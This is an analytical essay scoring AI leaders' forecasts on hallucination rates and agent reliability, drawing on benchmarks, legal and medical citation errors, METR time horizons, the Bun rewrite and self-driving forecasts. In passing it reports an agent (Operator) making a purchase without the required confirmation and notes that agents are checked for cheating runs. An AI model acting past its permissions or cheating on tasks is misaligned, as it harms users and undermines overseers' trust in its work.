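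His November 2024 forecast can't fairly be scored before November 2027, since "several years" surely means at least three. He also tied progress to more computation, and the evidence for that is mixed. On HalluHard's legal questions, without search, turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning at the lowest setting cut its hallucination rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% regardless of how long it reasoned. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason longer also write longer answers, with more claims that can be wrong.

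Huang's February 2026 statement described the present, and it was wrong when he made it. Even with search, that winter's models got about a third of their claims wrong on HalluHard. Models made far fewer errors in everyday use, but OpenAI's figures from two months earlier still showed a major error in 5.8% of answers from the thinking version of GPT-5.2. At that rate, someone who asked it five questions a day would get about two such answers a week.

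That also rules out the reading that errors had become too rare to notice, unless people miss them because the links look right. The other charitable reading, "significantly less", is true, but Huang had already said that to investors in August 2025. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 that month, with browsing on, support the August statement, so it counts as met.

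## Dario Amodei, 2025: fewer hallucinations than humans

About eight months before Huang told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a weaker claim. At the press briefing for Anthropic's first developer conference, Code with Claude, held in San Francisco on 22 May 2025, a TechCrunch reporter asked him about hallucination. Amodei said it "really depends how you measure it", but he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* also includes the exchange.

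Amodei was arguing that hallucination would not keep AI from reaching human-level intelligence. He said that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes, so a model's mistakes don't count against its intelligence. He conceded that how confidently models state falsehoods might be a problem.

Altman, Suleyman and Habib had all talked about eliminating most or all hallucination. Amodei compared models with people, which is a reasonable standard for anyone deciding whether to give a job to a model or a person. But checking his claim requires error rates for both, and the human rate is often harder to find. The claim should be tested as of May 2025.

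### The tests behind the claim

TechCrunch's report doesn't mention any test. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), published four days later, says that recent internal tests had shown Claude 3.5 beating people on "structured factual quizzes", but it doesn't name the tests, give the number of questions or describe the people.

Business Today also quotes Amodei as saying that "humans do that a lot", meaning that they confidently say things that are wrong, and places the remark at VivaTech 2025, a technology fair in Paris. But the article is dated 26 May, and the organisers' announcement that April gave the fair's dates as 11 to 14 June (VivaTech (2025)). Forrester's *What To Expect At Viva Technology 2025* (2025) names Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, as the Anthropic speaker. Amodei may have said the words somewhere else, but an article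 that places them at an event that hadn't happened yet is a poor basis for believing in tests that it doesn't identify.

### What a fair comparison needs

Even a well-documented quiz would leave much of the comparison unsettled, because the result can depend on whether participants may decline to answer. On OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, o3, the company's leading reasoning model in May 2025, got 49% right and 51% wrong from memory. An ordinary person who was free to decline might get 3 of every 100 right and 2 wrong, and say "no idea" to the other 95. Those scores are invented, but probably close to realistic. The person's error rate would be 49 points lower than o3's. If the same person had to guess every time, they might get 4 right and 96 wrong, which would put their error rate 45 points above o3's even though they knew about as much as before.

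Access to sources matters just as much. The trainer who rechecked 1,000 SimpleQA questions, presumably with web access, matched the agreed answers 94.4% of the time. Comparing that with o3's 49% would be unfair, because o3 had no web access. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% for GPT-5 with search, which is a tie, since chance alone could move a score on 1,000 questions by more than a point. This comparison isn't quite a test of Amodei's claim, because GPT-5 came out eleven weeks after he spoke. It also favours people, because two people had already agreed on the answer to each question.

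The people and the model should also get the same questions, and the result depends on which people are chosen. A model that answers legal questions better than a plumber may still do worse than a lawyer. For paid work, the expert is usually the right comparison, because that is who people would otherwise hire.

### How often researchers misquote each other

The best figures on human accuracy in expert work come from medicine. When a paper cites a source for a finding, a reader can check whether the source supports it. Fan and colleagues ran almost the same check on models.

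*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies and found that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, 11.9% seriously. A "quotation" here is any claim with a citation, not only words in quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9% were wrong, 8.0% seriously.

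Most of that apparent improvement comes from a change in how the error rate is calculated. Many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of sources instead of the number of quotations, and authors cite each source about 1.56 times on average. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* showed in 2017 that dividing by sources inflates the rate. The same data gave 24 errors per 100 references but 14.5 per 100 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the studies from 2015, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

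The errors range from minor to serious. One paper made a minor error by mentioning "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. The 16.9% figure is rough, because results vary so much between studies that the next one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. It does measure human error, since the quotations date from 1984 to 2022 and hardly any could have been written with ChatGPT.

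On HalluHard's research questions, with search enabled, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Both models are newer than any Amodei could have had in mind, and both did clearly worse than the medical authors. But the models had a harder task, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects and a model has to answer whatever the user asks. Someone writing a paper works in their own field for months and can cut a sentence they can't support. These differences could explain some, perhaps much, of the gap, but the figures don't support the idea that models already hallucinated less than humans.

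### How often newspapers get it wrong

Amodei mentioned broadcasters, and the closest thing to a measurement of their accuracy is Scott Maier's work on newspapers. Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, asked the people quoted in 4,800 articles from 14 American papers to look for mistakes. They alleged errors in 61% of the stories, according to Jonathan Stray's summary of the 2005 study. In the first such survey, about 70 years earlier, the figure was 46%, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006).

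The people in a story are not neutral judges of its accuracy. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast asked the reporters about the alleged mistakes, and they disputed most of them, many of which were differences of opinion about emphasis. Maier later excluded such complaints and counted only hard factual errors. Even so, Slate reported that the roughly 69% of 3,600 sources who replied found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked.

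Counting errors per claim is fairer than counting flawed stories and answers, because a newspaper story is much longer than a chatbot's answer and has more places to go wrong. Half of the newspaper stories contained errors, while an audit by European broadcasters found major accuracy problems in 20% of AI news answers. But Maier's sources found only slightly more than one error per story (2,615 in about 2,480). In OpenAI's tests on real ChatGPT conversations, about 13% of the claims by GPT-4o and o3, both on sale in May 2025, were false. One error per story would match that rate only if each story contained about eight checkable claims, and most contain far more.

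The sources will have missed errors on matters they knew nothing about. But in a story with 40 claims, they would have had to miss four out of every five errors for the newspaper to be as inaccurate as ChatGPT. I suspect newspapers still made fewer errors per claim in May 2025. By August, when the thinking version of GPT-5 cut the figure to 4.5%, the two were too close for data this rough to show which was more accurate.

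### 2,334 court cases

The second half of Amodei's remark, about "more surprising ways", needs different evidence. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the largest collection of it. He began his database in April 2025 because he was teaching lawyers about language models and could find little data on hallucination.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion. He leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI. He finds the decisions through tips, targeted searches and automated tagging.

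His best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written. A human assistant may well misremember a case, but one who isn't trying to deceive anyone will hardly ever produce the full text of a nonexistent opinion on request, including the judges' names.

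The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the story would spread and make other lawyers wary. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), a short post about the database, he called that assumption naive. Charlotin's database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a separate list of UK cases, knew of two or three in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely dealt with the problem by now. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he admits that he "was proved wrong".

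The growth may have peaked. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models, but some of it is probably due to delays in finding cases. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, and grew by 150 in about the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new ones were decisions from earlier quarters that Charlotin had only just found. The figures for the summer may therefore still go up.

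### Why the count is not a rate

These totals don't measure how often AI gets a citation wrong. That rate depends on how many AI-written citations appear in court filings and how many of them are false, including the ones nobody noticed. Charlotin's count covers only some of the false ones, and nobody has counted all the AI-written citations.

If lawyers file four times as many AI-written briefs as last year and the share containing a fake case halves, the number of briefs with fake cases doubles. AI use has certainly been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes, which raises the number found even if nothing else changes.

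Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with the roughly 40 million filed in the United States since January 2023, a rate of one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has a reason to prefer a low rate. Most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI, so the rate understates the risk for someone who uses AI. Charlotin doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered", although in July 2025 he suspected that there were "many, many, many more" than he had found.

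The database also can't show whether models hallucinate less often than humans, because it has no entries for lawyers who got a citation wrong without AI. Nor can it show which models hallucinate least, because most of the entries on American lawyers don't include which tool the lawyer used.

### Fewer errors that more people miss

Suppose a junior lawyer gets 10 citations in every 100 wrong, and the partner who reviews the brief catches 9 of them. One error reaches the court. A model gets only 4 wrong, but the partner catches only 2, so two errors reach the court. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *d* the share of errors that a reviewer detects, the rate that gets through is

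*e* × (1 − *d*).

A model with a lower *e* can therefore still do more damage if its *d* is low enough. The figures in the example are invented, but *d* is likely to be lower for strange errors because reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes people make. They check the difficult passages, trust the easy ones, and take fluent, well-formatted prose as a sign that the writer knew the subject, so they can miss a perfectly formatted citation to a case that a model made up.

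Lawyers' tools were also built around human mistakes. Hicks points out that commercial services have warned lawyers for decades when a court has overturned a case. In 2024 her organisation, the non-profit Free Law Project, launched a tool few people had needed before, which checks in bulk whether the cases in a brief exist at all.

Experienced professionals have missed these errors. The same month Amodei spoke, a lawyer representing Anthropic had to apologise in court for a citation in which Claude got names and titles wrong. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

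Fabricated references also appear in medical journals. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found that 4,046, or one in 24,000, were to publications that don't exist. The rate is rising fast. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit couldn't establish the cause. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists careless use of AI, fraud, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as possible causes. It also notes that the audit skipped references without an identifier from the PubMed database, so the true number is probably higher. Topaz told ThePrint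 that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

People are not good at catching ordinary human errors either, so that last figure is less damning than it looks. Newspapers corrected 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories in Maier's count, or just under 2%. For forty years, one medical quotation in six has been wrong despite peer review. So *d* is low for familiar errors too, at least where nobody has a motive to check. Courts are different because opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes.

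An invented case is also easy to catch once someone thinks to look it up, and software can check in seconds. Perhaps for this reason, the errors in court filings are becoming less strange. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Lawyers have always made mistakes like these, and only a careful reader who knows the case will find them.

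### Verdicts by task

Amodei said the answer depends on how you measure it, and he was right. The table uses the closest figures available for each task. The human figures in the first two rows are for the invented person.

| Task | People | Models | Fewer errors than people in May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts from memory, guessing required | About 96% wrong | o3: 51% wrong | Met, against ordinary people |
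| The same, free to decline | About 2% wrong | o3: 51% wrong | Missed |
| Short facts, with the web | 5.6% didn't match | GPT-5, later that year: 4.9% wrong | Unproven in May, level by August |
| Citing research papers | 16.9% wrong, 8.0% seriously | 2025–26 models with search: 30% to 52% unsupported | Missed, though the models had harder questions |
| Reporting and explaining news or other facts | About one error per newspaper story | GPT-4o and o3 in ChatGPT: 13% of claims | Probably missed |
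| Citing cases in court | Unknown | Unknown | Can't be scored |

The models clearly beat people only when people must answer every question from memory. That rarely happens outside a quiz, since people at work can usually say they don't know or look up the answer. Amodei may have had such a quiz in mind, and he was very likely right about that case.

His remark about "more surprising ways" counts as met. *Mata v. Avianca* was already two years old when he made it.

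## Suleyman and Altman, 2025: agents that do people's work

Amodei was comparing single answers, but an agent takes many steps, often with nobody reading each one, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Around New Year 2025, two company heads predicted that agents would be doing useful work within a year.

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". He expected them to "materially change the output of companies". Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, wrote in his year-end piece that AI would "start to do things on your behalf" in 2025. He added that useful agents still faced "many formidable hurdles", such as connecting to all the other systems they would need.

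Both forecasts are weaker than they sound, because Altman wrote "may" and "first" and Suleyman wrote "start". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific soon afterwards. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Weil said ChatGPT would go from being clever to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

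Neither Altman nor Suleyman explained why it would happen that year. Newport suggests they expected it because agents had become good at multi-step programming, and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other work. Scoring these forecasts depends mainly on whether it did, so software and everyday errands need separate verdicts.

### What the errand agents could do by December

In December 2025, Bloomberg asked Suleyman in an interview whether AI had booked tickets or bought a gift for him. Microsoft had a feature for this, Copilot Actions, which typed and clicked buttons in a web browser. "We're still experimenting," he said. "It can do it. It doesn't always get it right." The feature was in "dev mode" and not generally available.

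He admitted that it could buy the wrong thing, but said that it always asked permission before the next action, "so it's quite safe". Asking permission makes mistakes less harmful, but the user has to stay and watch, and most people could book a hotel room themselves in that time. Agents can also fail to ask. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, made a purchase without the required confirmation.

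OpenAI's later product, ChatGPT Agent, had trouble with much simpler tasks. In one case Newport reports, it spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport concluded in January 2026 that the promised change hadn't happened, because nobody had built an equivalent of the coding agents for other kinds of work.

Suleyman made two new forecasts in the Bloomberg interview. He said the technology would work within six or twelve months or, "worst case, 18 months", which would be June 2027. Asked whether the interviewer could be using an autonomous agent to buy Christmas presents a year later, he replied, "I'm pretty certain that you will be."

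### Karpathy's decade and the march of nines

Two months before that interview, Andrej Karpathy gave a much longer estimate. He worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry", and that this would be the decade of agents, not the year.

Karpathy used coding agents every day and called them extremely impressive. But he judged agents by a high standard, whether a company would hire one in place of an employee or intern. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and couldn't remember what someone had told them. Willison (2025) noticed that whether 2025 was the year of agents depends heavily on the definition. The day before he heard the interview, he had accepted that it was, using a different definition.

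Karpathy's ten-year estimate was mostly intuition. He said it "just feels like a decade to me", based on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and his sense that the remaining problems were hard but solvable.

He had a better argument for why the last part takes so long. He called 90% reliability in a demonstration the first nine, 99% the second and 99.9% the third, and said "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla. So most of the work may remain on a product that looks 90% finished.

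The value of a nine is clearest in a task with many steps. Suppose each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ruins the task. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
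| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent take on tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. If every nine also takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy thinks, then the length of tasks an agent can manage should grow exponentially with steady work. This makes his argument less pessimistic than it first appears.

Patel objected that self-driving was a special case. He said Tesla and its rivals had to build perception and common sense almost from scratch, while agents get much of that from the language model, and that mistakes on the road do more harm. Karpathy was not convinced that language models provide so much of what agents need, and he pointed out that a mistake in software can leak the personal data of millions of people. He agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical.

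How many nines a job needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Someone who wants a first draft of a program might be happy with one nine, since they can run the program to check whether it works.

### LeCun's argument and its weak point

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued since 2023 that the same arithmetic condemns language models altogether. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing ever brings it back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

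(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The chance that an answer is right shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. If each token has only a 0.1% chance (*e*) of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. LeCun concluded that better training could not fix this and that developers would have to replace the design.

The formula is correct if every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before it, and no failure can be repaired. The second assumption is false for an agent that checks its work. If the agent catches and fixes a share *d* of its errors before going on, the error rate per step falls from *e* to *e* × (1 − *d*). The same formula applies when a law partner reviews a junior's brief. With *e* at 1% and *d* at 90%, checking adds a nine to the reliability of each step, raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37%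 to 90%.

But *d* is not always high. A model that misinterprets an instruction will probably misinterpret it again when it checks the result, and so miss the error. A repair can also introduce a new error, as in Sutskever's story of the model that swaps one bug for another. The best checks come from outside the model. A programming agent can run the program and a set of tests, whose results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own code. An agent buying a present has no such test and may get no sign that it chose the wrong size until the parcel arrives.

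This difference between software and errands explains a good deal of what happened in 2025.

### Eight runs in a row

A business that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Some tests therefore measure the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task (pass^*k*). If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (0.9⁸). Developers more often quote the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*). For the same agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%.

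The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always succeeded on the same nine tasks in ten, the figure would be 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between the two.

τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk from 2024, made this kind of repeated test well known. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. It is one of the two tests in Rabanser and colleagues' Princeton study, which found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. Accuracy rose significantly when they dropped the faulty tasks, so some of the "unreliability" in older results was the test's own fault.

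Results were quite different across the study's four parts of reliability. Consistency was low even though the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice wherever they could. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but not in the same order.

The researchers made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and most agents coped well. Oddly, many did worse when someone merely reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Customers reword requests constantly, so this weakness matters more in practice than tool failures.

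Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. Calibration had improved, but on GAIA, the study's general assistant test, models had become no better at telling their successes from their failures, and a few of the newest were worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help the user identify which tasks it failed.

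The most common safety violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results are directly relevant to the 2025 forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a programmer reviews the work before it takes effect. Nobody does this for an agent that acts alone, so a 90% success rate that is fine for a coding assistant can be unacceptable for such an agent.

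### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of what agents can do come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It works like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task, and uses their typical time as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.
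2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from two to four.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

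A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals also start each task without prior context, so two hours is the time a new hire would need, not someone who already knows the project.

In the first half of 2025, the leading models had 50% horizons of between one and two hours. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for o3, released that April, as 1 hour 32 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, released in August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. So in the summer of 2025, an employer who wanted an agent to succeed four times out of five had to keep its tasks under half an hour.

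The 50% horizon then grew from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

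The latest figures are very uncertain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the new models. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It says the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would mean a little over two hours at 80%.

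METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. The data can't support such a precise figure, but the estimate shows how far a model with a two-hour horizon was from working unsupervised.

Two re-analyses from late 2026 suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the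 time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked, while the growth since GPT-5 has been in the harder range.

### What the horizons imply about compounding errors

METR's results also allow a rough test of LeCun's formula. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, GPT-5's success rate would halve with every additional 2 hours 17 minutes of task length. It would be about 6% on a nine-hour task, but METR's curve gives about 24%. The same assumption predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed more often than the formula predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones.

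Recovery from mistakes may explain some of this, but differences between tasks probably explain more. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of them, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

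So task length often isn't why the agent fails. A task that GPT-5 always fails contains something the model can't do, and more attempts won't help.

The growth in horizons fits Karpathy's argument better. *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports that horizons used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year, and have recently grown about tenfold a year. If errors simply compounded, a tenfold increase would take one more nine of reliability per step. The recent pace would then add a nine every year, and the older pace would add one about every two years, which is close to the two or three in five years that Karpathy remembers from Tesla. A decade at either rate would add at least five nines. So for tasks like METR's, his forecast looks too pessimistic unless progress slows.

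Most jobs, though, are unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new, more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

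Data from inside the AI companies also suggests that ordinary work is harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because other people extrapolated those horizons from general test scores, rather than METR measuring them. But even a tenfold gap would reduce an estimated horizon of a full working day to less than an hour.

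### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The most striking piece of agent work in 2026 was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Bun's command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, was tired of crashes and memory leaks from managing memory by hand in the programming language Zig. He had Claude rewrite the whole program in Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

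Sumner supervised the work alone. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig and that the rewrite took 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

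One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the fixes. The new code passed Bun's existing tests on six platforms, with none removed or skipped, before Sumner merged it into the main version on 14 May. The team later found 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) and says it has fixed them.

The rewrite is a good counterexample to LeCun's version of the arithmetic. It consists of 6,502 commits, or recorded changes. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right and nobody could fix the wrong ones, the chance of a working program would be about 0.15%. There were certainly mistakes, but the tests and the other agents caught enough of them for the program to work.

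The task was also close to ideal for an agent because it was defined more exactly than most employers can define a job. The old program showed what the new one should do, and a large set of tests could show where the two differed.

Sumner had an interest in the rewrite's success. He disclosed in the announcement by Bun (2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, that he worked at Anthropic, and that he had used a version of Claude Fable 5 before its release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, saw the rewrite as marketing and pointed out that it still had no stable release on 27 July. The number of open changes proposed by the project's bot also rose, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July.

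Bun kept postponing the release of version 1.4. Piirainen lists the promises in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, starting with 7 July and reaching "let's say tomorrow" on 17 August. By then the team had spent more than three months on a rewrite that took 11 days to produce. Some of that time went to other improvements, since Bun announced that the version would fix over 3,000 issues. Still, the delay looks very much like the gap Karpathy described between a demonstration and a product.

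However, many people were already using the new code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on it since a version released on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed" the change, as one would expect with a reliable replacement.

### Scoring the forecasts

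Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so his forecast could not turn out false, and it is more useful to judge whether they did. In software they had, in the sense that by the end of the year programmers gave agents tasks every day and reviewed the results. But nobody could yet hire an agent in place of an intern, which was Karpathy's standard.

The evidence that agents changed the output of companies comes mostly from 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. That is a material change in output, though only at a company that builds such agents. Readers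 also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Suleyman's forecast was about agents doing things for ordinary users. They began to do so in 2025, so he was right in the narrowest sense. But his company's feature was still experimental that December, and users who have to approve every click still do part of the work themselves. Weil's bolder forecast was less accurate.

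| Forecast for 2025 | Software work | Everyday errands |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents "join the workforce" | Partly met: daily use, under review | Missed |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | Met late, in 2026, at Anthropic at least | Missed |
| Suleyman: AI starts to do things for users | Met | Partly met: experimental and unreliable |
| Weil: ChatGPT does paperwork and books hotels | Does not apply | Missed |

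Gary Marcus predicted the opposite. He told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised for agents, and called the products "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". That phrase described the errand agents of 2025 well. His prediction has no deadline, and the Bun rewrite is evidence against it for software.

Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until October 2035, so it is still open, as are both of Suleyman's newer forecasts. Suleyman's forecast about Christmas presents has a deadline this month. A fair test would be whether an ordinary shopper can give an agent a list and a budget and get the right presents without stepping in.

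## Driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

Sutskever and Karpathy both used self-driving cars to judge how long AI would take to become reliable. Companies have made public forecasts about them since at least 2012, so most of the deadlines have passed. A few of the forecasts came true some years late.

Many of the forecasts do not clearly distinguish between a car that drives itself while a person watches and one that needs no person to watch it. Driverless operation means driving on public roads with nobody in the vehicle responsible for taking over. Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and brakes but needs a driver's constant attention, a Level 4 car needs no driver within certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

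### Two forecasts in one afternoon

On 25 September 2012, California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. A reporter asked Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, when everyday people would have the cars. According to *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*, a news report of the event, Brin hoped that more Google employees could try them within a year and the public "within several years after that". He said he didn't want to overpromise, but added that one could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could try the technology.

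Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported a second forecast from the same event, that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade. Google's dozen driverless cars had driven 300,000 miles by then.

The cars had gone at most about 50,000 miles without a driver having to take over for safety, a distance Brin called "not good enough". He also said that "there are never enough 'nines'", thirteen years before Karpathy described his march of nines.

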